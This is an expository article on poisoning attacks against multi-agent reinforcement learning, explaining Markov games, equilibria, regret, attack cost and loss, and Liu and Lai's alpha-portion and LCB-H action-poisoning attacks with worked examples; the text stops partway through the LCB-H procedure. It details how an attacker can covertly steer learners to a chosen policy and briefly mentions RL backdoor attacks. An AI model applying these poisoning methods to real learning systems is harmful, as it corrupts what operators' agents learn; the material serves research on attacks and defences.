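# Action poisoning and reward poisoning in multi-agent reinforcement learning: the limits of each attack and what the attacker must know

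## Learning agents in a shared environment, and an attacker between them and it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation (the state), picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as learning, from noisy samples, a decision rule that approximately maximises long-term reward without direct access to an accurate description of the environment. Without such a description, the agent depends on the record of its actions and the rewards that followed, so anyone who can falsify that record can steer what the agent learns.

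Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several such agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers have applied it to poker, traffic signals, autonomous driving and cooperative robots. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who sits between the agents and the environment while the agents learn. The attacker can replace the actions the agents send (action poisoning) and change the rewards that come back (reward poisoning). The attacker wants the agents to learn a joint behaviour of its choosing, called the target policy.

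### Markov games

The usual model for this situation is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has $m$ agents, a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions for each agent. Play runs in episodes of $H$ steps. At step $h$, all agents observe the state $s$ and simultaneously choose their actions, which form the joint action $\mathbf a = (a_1,\dots,a_m)$. The environment then gives each agent $i$ a random reward between 0 and 1, with mean $R_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)$, and draws the next state from a probability distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s,\mathbf a)$. Over $K$ episodes, the agents take $T = KH$ steps.

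The smallest useful example has two agents, one state and one step, and Liu and Lai use it in one of their proofs. Each cell lists agent 1's mean reward, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Despite the labels this is not the prisoner's dilemma. The two agents always earn the same amount, and defecting never pays.

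The definition of a Markov game does not tie one agent's rewards to another's. Identical rewards, as in the table, make the game purely cooperative, and setting $R_2 = 1 - R_1$ makes it purely competitive. Most situations fall in between, like the recycling robots that Liu and Lai simulate. A fully charged robot that searches for empty cans has an expected reward of 0.2 plus an equal share of 0.9, which comes to 0.5 when three robots search and 0.65 when two do. The robots therefore compete for cans even though they do the same job. A theorem about general Markov games applies to cooperative, competitive and mixed cases.

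A policy is a rule that fixes, for each state and step, the probability with which an agent takes each of its actions. It is deterministic if it always picks a single action, as the target policies in this literature do, and Markov if it depends only on the current state and step. The value $V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward agent $i$ can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$, when all agents follow the joint policy $\pi$. The action-value $Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s,\mathbf a)$ is the same expectation when the agents take joint action $\mathbf a$ at step $h$ and follow $\pi$ afterwards:

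$$Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s,\mathbf a)=R_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s').$$

The value is the average of $Q$ over the joint actions that $\pi$ produces. The game in the table has no later step, so $Q$ is the number in the cell, and if both agents choose actions by tossing fair coins, each has a value of 0.525. In longer games the second term also counts, so an action with a poor immediate reward can be worth taking because of the state it leads to.

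Agent $i$'s best response is the policy that gives it the highest value when all other agents' policies stay fixed. In the table, cooperating is the best response whatever the partner does. It beats defecting by 0.5 against a partner who cooperates and by 0.4 against a partner who defects.

### Equilibrium and regret

A single agent in a fixed environment has an optimal policy. With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, so theorists look instead for an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Liu and Lai take their definitions from *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

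In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently of one another, and no agent can raise its value by changing only its own policy. In an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by doing so. A correlated equilibrium does not require this independence. An imagined mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by departing from its recommendation after seeing it. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) requires only that no agent gains by committing to a different policy before seeing any recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) traces correlated equilibria to Robert Aumann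 in 1974 and the coarse version to Moulin and Vial in 1978.

The difference between the last two notions affects what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose two agents each have actions A, B and C. Each gets a reward of 1 if both play A or both play B. An agent that plays A or B against a partner's C gets 0.1, and every other outcome gives 0. Let the mediator recommend A to both, B to both or C to both, with equal chances. An obedient agent's expected reward is 2/3. An agent that commits in advance to A can expect only about 0.37, and committing to B or C does no better, so the arrangement is a CCE. But an agent told to play C would do better to play A, so a CCE can include an action that is a mistake every time it is played.

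Making the target policy a Nash equilibrium is not enough for the attacker, because algorithms that guarantee only an approximate CCE may settle on a different CCE. Liu and Lai therefore require the target to be the only Nash equilibrium of the altered game. They also require that a joint policy that avoids the target's joint action in every state not be even an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE. The unaltered table already has this property for joint cooperation. If an agent defects with probability $p$, it could gain at least $0.4p$ by committing to cooperate, so no CCE contains any defection.

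Learning enters through regret. The regret of agent $i$ after $K$ episodes is the amount by which its total value falls short of what the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned against the policies the others actually used:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i=\max_{\mu}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_{i,1}^{(\mu,\,\pi_{-i}^k)}(s_1^k)\;-\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_{i,1}^{\pi^k}(s_1^k).$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over the policies available to agent $i$, $\pi^k$ is the joint policy in episode $k$, $\pi_{-i}^k$ is the other agents' part of that policy, and $s_1^k$ is the first state. A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per step goes to zero.

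In one-shot games, which have a single state and a single step, low regret for every agent leads directly to a CCE. If the mediator's distribution is the average of all joint play so far, the most an agent could gain by committing to a fixed action is exactly its average regret. For example, if no agent's regret exceeds 100 after 10,000 rounds, average play is a CCE to within 0.01.

Markov games are harder, because an agent that deviates also changes which states it will meet later, while the other agents keep changing their policies. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm, run independently by all agents, can guarantee each of them sublinear regret in every such game. The proof makes the standard assumption that computing Nash equilibria is intractable. The result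 holds for two-player games if the agents use Markov policies and, under a slightly stronger assumption, for three-player games if they may use any policy. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) had reached a positive result by measuring regret only against Markov policies.

*Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) gives a self-play algorithm that finds a CCE with an error that shrinks like $\log T/T$. It is harder to keep regret low while every agent learns from its own feedback alone. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives a guarantee for agents that share nothing, but its error after $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order $K^{-3/(3H+1)}$, even when each agent observes its exact action-values. With ten steps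 per episode, and ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about 20 billion episodes.

### V-learning

The learners in Liu and Lai's experiments use V-learning, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues. Each agent runs its own copy, and the copies do not communicate during training. For every state and step the agent keeps an estimate of the value, a count of visits, and a probability for each of its own actions. The estimate starts at the highest conceivable value and the probabilities start equal. On each visit the agent does the following:

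1. It draws an action from its current probabilities and observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It moves its value estimate a little towards $r + V_{h+1}(s')$ plus a bonus, which encourages exploration and shrinks as visits accumulate. The weight of the $t$-th visit is $(H+1)/(H+t)$.
3. It passes the loss $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ to a bandit algorithm, which shifts probability away from actions that have done badly.

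A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options and observes only the payoff of the one it chose. V-learning uses adversarial bandit algorithms, whose guarantees hold even if the payoffs change arbitrarily over time. It needs these guarantees because each agent's payoffs change as the other agents learn.

V-learning is practical because the agent never estimates the value of joint actions. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, but each copy of V-learning handles only its own agent's ten. Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning produces an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE within about $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the largest number of actions any agent has. The agents generate this CCE from their training history, using a common random seed to pick the same past episodes and replaying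 the policies they held then. The guarantee does not cover the policies they play during training, and Foster and colleagues show that these cannot have sublinear regret in general, again assuming that Nash equilibria are intractable. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games in which an agent's reward depends on its own action and an aggregate of everyone else's.

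### One poisoned step

The attacker observes the state, the agents' actions and the rewards. A step under attack runs in this order:

1. The agents observe the state $s$ and choose the joint action $\mathbf a$.
2. The attacker may replace any agent's action with another from that agent's own list. The result is a joint action $\tilde{\mathbf a}$, which may equal $\mathbf a$.
3. The environment receives $\tilde{\mathbf a}$. It issues rewards with means $R_{i,h}(s,\tilde{\mathbf a})$ and draws the next state from $P_h(\cdot\mid s,\tilde{\mathbf a})$.
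4. The attacker may change agent $i$'s reward $r_i$ to $\tilde r_i$ before the agent receives it.
5. Each agent receives its reward, observes the true next state, and updates as though $\mathbf a$ had produced both.

Replacing one agent's action corrupts the data of every agent whose reward depends on that action. Suppose the attacker wants both agents in the table to defect, and in some round agent 1 cooperates while agent 2 defects. Without the attack, each would earn 0.5 on average. The attacker changes agent 1's action to defection, so the environment receives two defections and pays each agent 0.1, ignoring noise. The attacker then cuts agent 1's reward to zero and leaves agent 2's unchanged. Agent 1 records that it cooperated and earned nothing. Agent 2's record is also false, although the attacker changed neither its action nor its reward. Agent 2 defected against a partner who chose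 to cooperate and received 0.1, where the true game pays 0.5 on average.

In this round, the attacker replaced one action and removed 0.1 of reward, and both changes count toward the attack's total interference. A worthwhile attack keeps such interventions rare in the long run.

### The post-attack game

If the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current step, the state and the joint action, the attacker and the environment together behave like another Markov game. The agents learn this post-attack game. If the attacker's rule changes over time, the game the agents face also changes.

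Action poisoning and reward poisoning alter the game in very different ways. Let $\mathbb A_h(\mathbf a'\mid s,\mathbf a)$ be the probability that the attacker sends $\mathbf a'$ when the agents chose $\mathbf a$. Under action poisoning alone the new transitions and mean rewards are

$$\tilde P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{\mathbf a'}\mathbb A_h(\mathbf a'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a'),\qquad \tilde R_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{\mathbf a'}\mathbb A_h(\mathbf a'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,R_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a').$$

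Every entry of the new game is a weighted average of existing entries, and the same weights apply to all agents' rewards and to the transitions. An attacker who turns joint cooperation into joint defection half the time changes the top-left cell of the table from 1 to 0.55 for both agents. Whatever weights the attacker chooses, it cannot move a cell below 0.1 or above 1, or make the two agents' rewards differ.

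Reward poisoning has no such restriction on rewards. The attacker can set each agent's reward for each joint action separately, anywhere between 0 and 1, and so could turn the table into a prisoner's dilemma or a contest. Liu and Lai impose these bounds because rewards outside the normal range would be easy to notice. However, the attacker can't change the transitions. If a joint action leads to a state where the agents can earn large rewards, it still leads there after the attack, and the attacker has to offset that advantage by changing rewards alone. Being unable to change transitions doesn't matter in a one-step game, because the game ends before any later state can affect what the agents earn.

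An agent that learns independently has difficulty noticing when an attacker changes its actions or rewards. Yorulmaz and colleagues formalize how the other agents' policies combine with the environment into a single-agent problem, which shifts whenever those agents update. The attacker's changes enter the agent's data in the same way.

Liu and Lai's general theorems assume agents whose regret is sublinear in every Markov game. Under the assumptions of Foster and colleagues' hardness results, efficient independent learners cannot meet this standard. The proofs require only a weaker condition, however, because they apply the regret bound only in the post-attack game. That game is much easier to learn than the worst case when the attacker has made one action best for each agent, whatever the others do. For V-learning, Liu and Lai drop the assumption and derive a bound from the guarantee of V-learning's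 bandit algorithm.

### Poisoning and its history

Poisoning acts on agents while they learn and changes the policies they end up with. Other research considers test-time attacks, which disturb what a trained agent observes so that it acts badly. These attacks leave the agent's policy unchanged, so the attacker must intervene each time it wants a bad action. Once poisoned agents have learned the target policy, they choose target actions unprompted and the attacker has little left to do. The total manipulation can therefore grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agents keep the poisoned policy if training then ends, but if they go on learning after the attacker has left, they face the original game again and can unlearn that policy.

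The earliest theory covered single agents and mostly reward poisoning. Jun and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker could control a bandit learner by changing its rewards, with the total change growing only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Ma and colleagues (2019) altered the rewards in recorded data before an agent learned from it, and Zhang and colleagues (2020) altered rewards during live learning. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) gave a reward attack that needs no prior knowledge of the environment. Liu and Lai brought action poisoning to single-agent reinforcement learning the same year in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, following others' experiments on deep learning agents and their own work on bandits.

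Gleave and colleagues (2020) and Guo and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who controls one of several learners and uses it against the others. In 2022, Ma, Wu and Zhu studied a designer who knows a game completely and changes its rewards so that no-regret players adopt a chosen joint action, and Wu and colleagues studied reward poisoning of recorded multi-agent data. Liu and Lai (2023) combined action and reward poisoning against several agents learning online. Their attacker controls none of the agents and, in the hardest setting, starts with no knowledge of the game.

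## How attack cost and attack success are measured

A poisoning attack aims to make the agents themselves choose the target actions. This is harder than controlling which actions reach the environment, since an attacker who replaced every action forever could send the environment any joint action, whatever the agents learned. An attack is therefore measured by both how much the attacker interferes and how far the agents' own choices fall short of the attacker's goal.

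### Cost and loss

In their single-agent paper of 2021, Liu and Lai counted replaced actions as the cost and the agent's non-target actions as the loss. Their 2023 paper sums over all agents and adds reward changes to the cost. After $K$ episodes of $H$ steps with $m$ agents, Liu and Lai define

$$\mathrm{Cost}=\sum_{k,h,i}\Big(\mathbb 1(a\neq\tilde a)+|r-\tilde r|\Big).$$

The sum runs over every episode $k$, step $h$ and agent $i$. The symbol $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In each term, $a$ is the action agent $i$ chose, $\tilde a$ is the action the environment received, $r$ is the reward the environment issued, and $\tilde r$ is the reward the agent received.

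For an attacker with a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, the loss counts the agents' non-target actions, with $a_{i,h}^k$ standing for agent $i$'s choice at step $h$ of episode $k$:

$$\mathrm{Loss1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1\big(a_{i,h}^k\neq\pi_{i,h}^\dagger(s_h^k)\big).$$

An attacker may instead have a reward function of its own, $R_\dagger$. To harm agent 1, for example, it could set $R_\dagger$ to one minus agent 1's reward. Its loss is then the reward it forgoes,

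$$\mathrm{Loss2}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V_{\dagger,1}^{\pi^*}(s_1^k)-V_{\dagger,1}^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\Big],$$

where $V_\dagger^{\pi}$ is the attacker's expected total reward when the agents follow $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises it.

In the earlier table, joint cooperation gives each agent a reward of 1, joint defection gives 0.1, and a mismatch gives 0.5. The attacker wants joint defection. Whenever an agent cooperates, the attacker changes that action to defection and cuts that agent's reward to zero. Suppose $R_\dagger$ is one minus agent 1's mean reward, the agents' policies pick the listed actions with certainty, and rewards equal their means.

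| Episode | Agents' choices | Actions replaced | Reward removed | Cost | Loss1 | Loss2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both cooperate | 2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 defects | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3 | 1.3 |

The environment received joint defection in all three episodes, so the attacker earned 0.9 each time. Loss2 is still 1.3 because it is calculated from the agents' own policies, without the replacement actions.

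If the target is the attacker's best policy, one non-target action can reduce the attacker's total reward by at most $H$, so Loss2 is at most $H$ times Loss1 in expectation. But a low Loss2 doesn't guarantee a low Loss1. If two policies serve the attacker equally well, the agents can keep following the one that isn't the target, in which case Loss1 keeps growing while Loss2 stays at zero.

### Efficient and successful attacks

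Liu and Lai call an attack successful if its total loss grows more slowly than the total number of steps $T=KH$, written $o(T)$. They call it efficient and successful if its total cost is also $o(T)$. The loss and cost of an efficient and successful attack may still grow without limit, but their averages per step must go to zero.

Requiring both cost and loss to be sublinear rules out some trivial attacks. An attacker who does nothing has no cost, but the agents in the table learn to cooperate and the loss grows with every round. The exchange attack, which Liu and Lai described in 2021, has the opposite problem. The attacker swaps the agent's best action and the target action whenever the agent picks either. The target then appears to be the best policy, so the agent learns it and the loss is sublinear. But the attacker then has to swap the agent's action at nearly every step, so the cost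 can reach order $T$. The environment also keeps receiving the best action, so the agent's expected reward doesn't fall.

Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, set the same two requirements: the target must be played in all but $o(T)$ rounds, and the attack's cost must be $o(T)$. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the agent take target actions in some constant share of the steps. Their attack exceeds this requirement. It replaces every non-target action, and they show that it makes only about $\sqrt T$ replacements, so the agent can deviate only about $\sqrt T$ times.

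### Why an equilibrium is not enough

Suppose the attacker poisons only the rewards in the table, cutting both agents' rewards to zero whenever their choices differ. Joint defection is now a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that cooperates alone drops from 0.1 to 0. Joint cooperation is also an equilibrium and gives ten times the reward. Agents that settle on joint cooperation have no regret, so their learning guarantees still hold. The attack cost is zero because their choices never differ, and Loss1 rises by 2 every round.

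Liu and Lai require the target policy to be the only Nash equilibrium of the post-attack game. They also require that no policy that avoids the target's joint action in every state be even an $\epsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Without the margin $\epsilon$, agents could settle on a policy that avoids the target entirely and leaves each of them only slightly worse off than its best alternative.

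These conditions still don't limit the loss by themselves. The requirement about policies that never play the target does not apply to a correlated policy that plays it one time in ten. The cost bounds depend on a stronger property, strict dominance, which means that in the post-attack game each agent's target action beats its alternatives by at least a fixed amount, whatever the other agents do.

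*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) notes that no-regret players may still play other strategies if payments only make the target at least as good as anything else for every player. A small extra payment for playing the target breaks the tie. If the extra payment is too small, players have little reason to play the target, and if it is too large, the total payment becomes large. With the right size, both the average payment and the players' average distance from the target shrink like the square root of their average regret.

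An attacker cannot make the target policy the unique equilibrium in states that play never reaches, because changing the policy there does not affect any agent's value. Liu and Lai therefore claim uniqueness only when the target policy can reach every state at every step.

### From regret to cost

In the example above, the combined attack on actions and rewards gives an agent a reward of 0.1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, whatever its partner chooses. An agent that cooperates in $N$ rounds therefore has a regret of $0.1N$, the extra reward it would have received by always defecting. If the agent's algorithm keeps regret below $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, the agent can cooperate at most $10\sqrt T$ times. Each cooperation adds 1.1 to the attack cost and each defection adds nothing, so with two agents the expected cost is at most $22\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, the expected cost is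 at most 22,000, and at most 1% of the agents' choices differ from the target action, defection.

Ma and colleagues prove the general version for one-shot games. In Markov games an action also affects later states, and the advantage of the target action has to include those effects. Let $g$ be the least amount by which the target action beats any other in the post-attack game, measured in action-value, when the agent follows the target afterwards and the others do anything. Let $N_i$ be the number of non-target actions agent $i$ takes, and let $\tilde V$ denote values in the post-attack game. If $R(T)$ bounds each agent's regret, then

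$$R(T)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Reg}_i\ \ge\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\tilde V_{i,1}^{(\pi_i^\dagger,\,\pi_{-i}^k)}(s_1^k)-\tilde V_{i,1}^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\Big]\ \ge\ g\,\mathbb E[N_i].$$

Regret compares the agent with its best fixed policy. The agent's part of the target is itself a fixed policy, so regret is at least the shortfall against the target. We can bound this shortfall by switching the agent to the target one step at a time, starting with the last step of the episode. Each switch leaves the agent's earlier choices unchanged and raises its value by at least $g$ times the probability that it would have deviated at that step. The shortfall is the sum of these gains over all $H$ steps, so it is at least $g$ times the expected number of deviations in the episode.

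Summing over agents gives the loss. If the attacker intervenes only when someone deviates and spends at most $c$ for each non-target action, the cost follows:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Loss1}]\le\frac{m\,R(T)}{g},\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{Cost}]\le\frac{c\,m\,R(T)}{g}.$$

When the attacker changes the action and reward of only the agent that deviated, $c$ is at most 2, one for the action and at most one for the reward. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the agents run, since the proof uses only their regret bound. Agents with lower regret deviate less often, which lowers the attack cost.

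Liu and Lai prove their upper bounds for particular attacks in this way, with different values of $g$ and $c$. Their action-only attack needs an extra condition, because its advantage at one step can depend on what the other agents do later. The bounds hold in expectation, so a single run can exceed them. For one agent, their 2021 paper gives a bound that holds with probability $1-p$, but its numerator has an extra term of order $H^2\sqrt{R(T)\log(1/p)}$.

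Rangi and colleagues argue that an attack must have a cost of at least order $\sqrt T$ to succeed against every learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$. They point to BARBAR-RL, whose regret stays near $\sqrt T+C^2$ when an attacker corrupts its data by a total of $C$. If $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, this regret is still sublinear, so the agent keeps close to the truly best policy and the attack fails.

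### Why the attacker must leave target play alone

By the same accounting, a successful attack can have a cost that is linear in $T$. If an attack succeeds, the agents play the target at all but $o(T)$ steps, so an attacker who incurs a fixed cost $b$ each time they do so has a total cost of $b(T-o(T))$ from those steps. Suppose the attacker in the table adds 0.01 to each agent's reward whenever both defect. If the attack succeeds, these additions total nearly 20,000 over a million rounds and nearly two million over a hundred million. Rangi and colleagues rule this out by defining their attacker as one that can intervene only when the agent's choice differs from the target.

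So the target's own rewards and transitions have to stay essentially as they are, and the attacker can only make the alternatives look worse. Impossibility results rely on this restriction by using a game whose target is so poor that the attacker can't make the alternatives look worse than it with the means available. In the table, joint defection already pays the lowest reward, 0.1, and an attacker who only replaces actions can't make any other cell pay less.

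For a single agent and reward poisoning alone, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two arguments into one test. It applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a list of features; ordinary finite models are a special case. The test solves an optimisation program to find the largest margin $\epsilon^*$ by which the attacker can make the target action beat the others in every state the target policy visits, while leaving the rewards for target play unchanged. If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the regret argument gives a sublinear-cost attack on any no-regret learner. If it is negative, the paper shows that every sublinear-cost attack fails against at least one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, which has no special defences.

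The converse covers only attacks with a fixed cost per round of target play, but that cost can also shrink over time. Ma and colleagues use a shrinking cost when the target already gives a player the worst possible payoff, which leaves no room to make the alternatives worse. At round $t$, their attacker makes the target better than the alternatives by a margin proportional to $t^{-1/4}$. Because the margin is smallest at round $T$, a player that deviates $N$ times in $T$ rounds has regret of at least order $N\,T^{-1/4}$. If regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$, then $N$ is at most of order $T^{3/4}$. The cost of target play also adds up to order $T^{3/4}$, so the attack is efficient and successful, though it costs more than the $\sqrt T$ that suffices when there is room for a fixed margin.

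This limits what the impossibility results establish. Liu and Lai prove theirs for attack rules that depend only on the state, the step and the joint action, which excludes reward changes that shrink from one episode to the next. Similarly, where $\epsilon^*$ is exactly zero, the proof by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues covers only the fixed reward changes that their program describes. When the margin is negative, shrinking the reward changes can't make an attack work, because the attacker has to make up a fixed deficit every time the agent plays the target.

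### What the measures leave out

The cost formula counts one replaced action the same as a reward change of 1, the full range of the reward. The theory does not justify this weighting. An attacker who has broken into a robot's motor controller may be able to change actions easily but not rewards at all. In the three-episode example, giving a replaced action a weight of 0.1 would cut the cost from 3.3 to 0.6. Any fixed positive weights give the same growth rate, so the choice of weights matters for comparing attacks or setting a budget but does not affect which attacks count as efficient. Rangi and colleagues report replaced actions, changed rewards and the total amount of reward change separately, so readers can apply their own weights.

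A more consequential assumption is that changes the agents never encounter add nothing to the attack cost. Ma and colleagues call the cost function application dependent and mention an alternative that counts the altered payoffs of every joint action, played or not. Under that rule, a fixed redesign has the same cost every round, even if it leaves the target joint action's payoffs unchanged, so its total cost grows linearly with the number of rounds. Counting only changes that take effect suits a hidden attacker who intercepts messages, but a regulator who has to announce a schedule of taxes might need to count every change.

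The formula also does not measure how conspicuous an attack is. A thousand reward changes of 0.001 cost as much as one change of 1, and the total is the same whether the changes come in a burst or over years. A low total is therefore weak evidence that nobody would notice the attack. Restricting the values an attacker may use may raise the cost only slightly. In a simulated game of rock-paper-scissors, Ma and colleagues replaced fractional payoffs with random draws from the game's extreme values, a win or a loss, while keeping the same averages. After ten million rounds, players chose the target in 88% of rounds under either method, and the cost per round was 0.41 with random draws and 0.40 with fractional payoffs.

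The regret argument also needs the bound $R(T)$ to hold in the game the attacker creates. A guarantee for all Markov games still applies if the attack rule is fixed and keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but if the attack changes over time, the learners need guarantees that hold under changing rewards. Agents built on neural networks usually have no such guarantee. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has to assume that its learners find nearly optimal policies efficiently, which theorists can prove for simpler algorithms.

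Finally, a sublinear total cost can be large for a long time. The attacker who adds 0.01 to each reward has a linear cost of about 0.02 per round, but the total stays below the guarantee of $22\sqrt T$ for the first 1.2 million rounds. Ma and colleagues' simulations show how slowly the averages can fall. In one game, three players decide whether to volunteer. If at least one volunteers, each non-volunteer gains 1 and the volunteers get nothing. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 10. The designer wanted all three to volunteer. The last column shows the reported cost per round multiplied by the number of rounds.

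| Rounds | Rounds in which all three volunteer | Cost per round | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60% | 0.98 | 9,800 |
| 100,000 | 82% | 0.44 | 44,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 94% | 0.15 | 150,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 98% | 0.05 | 500,000 |

Proven bounds can be far looser than this. Liu and Lai simulated their three recycling robots for ten million episodes of six steps, so an attacker could lose at most 60 million in reward. Yet a single term of their bound on Loss2 for V-learning exceeds 20 billion, and the bound would fall below the largest possible loss only after more than a trillion episodes. Cost and loss were already growing sublinearly in the simulation, so the problem is the bound's constants, not the attack.

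## Action poisoning: how it works and where it fails

An attacker who can only replace actions cannot invent rewards. In their 2021 paper on single agents, Liu and Lai give the example of an automated car whose brake force the attacker changes. The car brakes less than its learning program commanded, but the program records the outcome as the result of the commanded braking. The attacker can therefore mislead the learner only with outcomes the environment can produce, and for some targets no such outcomes are enough.

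### Attacking a single agent

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A, B and C, with average rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker wants it to learn to choose B. The table shows the average reward the agent receives for each choice under the exchange attack and under two versions of the α-portion attack, which Liu and Lai propose as a replacement for the exchange attack.

| Agent's choice | No attack | Exchange attack | α-portion, α = 1 | α-portion, α = 0.5 |
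|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| B (target) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

The exchange attack, described in the previous section, replaces A with B and B with A, and needs close to a million replacements over a million rounds.

The α-portion attack leaves the target action alone. When the agent chooses any other action, the attacker replaces it with the worst available action with probability $\alpha$ and with the target action with probability $1-\alpha$. This makes A look worse than it is, so B, the target, looks best. As the agent learns to choose B, the attacker intervenes less often, and the agent's actual earnings fall to 0.5.

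In longer episodes, the worst action is the one with the lowest action-value when the agent follows the target policy afterwards. Writing $V^\dagger$ and $Q^\dagger$ for values under the target policy, a non-target action $a$ followed by target play has the post-attack value

$$\tilde Q_h(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,V_h^{\dagger}(s)+\alpha\min_{a'}Q_h^{\dagger}(s,a').$$

This is below $V_h^\dagger(s)$ whenever some action is worse than the target action. Working backwards from the last step, Liu and Lai prove that the target policy is then optimal in the environment the agent experiences. The regret argument from the previous section turns this into a bound. If $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest difference between $V_h^\dagger(s)$ and $\min_{a}Q_h^\dagger(s,a)$ over all states and steps, then

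$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Cost}]\le\mathbb E[\mathrm{Loss}]\le\frac{R(T)}{\alpha\,\Delta_{\min}}.$$

In the example, the gap is 0.3. If the agent's regret is at most $\sqrt T$, the attacker replaces at most about 3,300 actions in a million rounds with $\alpha=1$, and at most about 6,700 with $\alpha=0.5$. An attacker who knows the environment has no reason to choose $\alpha$ below 1.

The attack depends on sending the worst action. If the attacker sent only the target action, B, every choice would give a reward of 0.5 and the agent would have no reason to prefer B. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related limit for backdoor attacks, which train an agent to take a chosen action whenever a trigger appears. Some earlier attacks occasionally forced the agent to take that action during training. The paper gives an environment in which a reward attack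 that keeps rewards between 0 and 1 fails even with forcing, because forcing the action does not change the values of the states that follow.

The α-portion attack needs $V_h^\dagger(s)>\min_a Q_h^\dagger(s,a)$ in every state and at every step. Liu and Lai summarise this as a requirement that the target not be the worst policy, but the condition is stricter. A target policy that picks the best action in nine states and the worst in a tenth state violates it, despite being far from the worst policy. In the example, an attacker who wants the agent to learn C has no worse action to substitute when the agent chooses something else. The attacker can make C look better than A only by interfering when the agent chooses C, and must keep interfering for as long as the agent keeps choosing it.

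### Finding the worst action by observation

The α-portion attack relies on knowing which action is worst. Liu and Lai's LCB-H attack works this out while the attack is under way. The attacker starts with a target policy and no knowledge of the environment or the agent's algorithm, a setting the 2021 paper calls black-box. For every state, step and action, it keeps an estimate $\hat Q$ of $Q^\dagger$ and a count $N$ of how often the environment has received that action there. It then proceeds as follows:

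1. If the agent chooses the target action, the attacker lets it through.
2. If the agent chooses anything else, the attacker sends the target action with probability $1-1/H$. With probability $1/H$, it sends the non-target action with the lowest value of
$$L_h(s,a)=\hat Q_h(s,a)-\big(e(H-h)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2SAT/p)}{N_h(s,a)}}.$$
3. At the end of the episode, the attacker updates its estimates for the actions the environment received.

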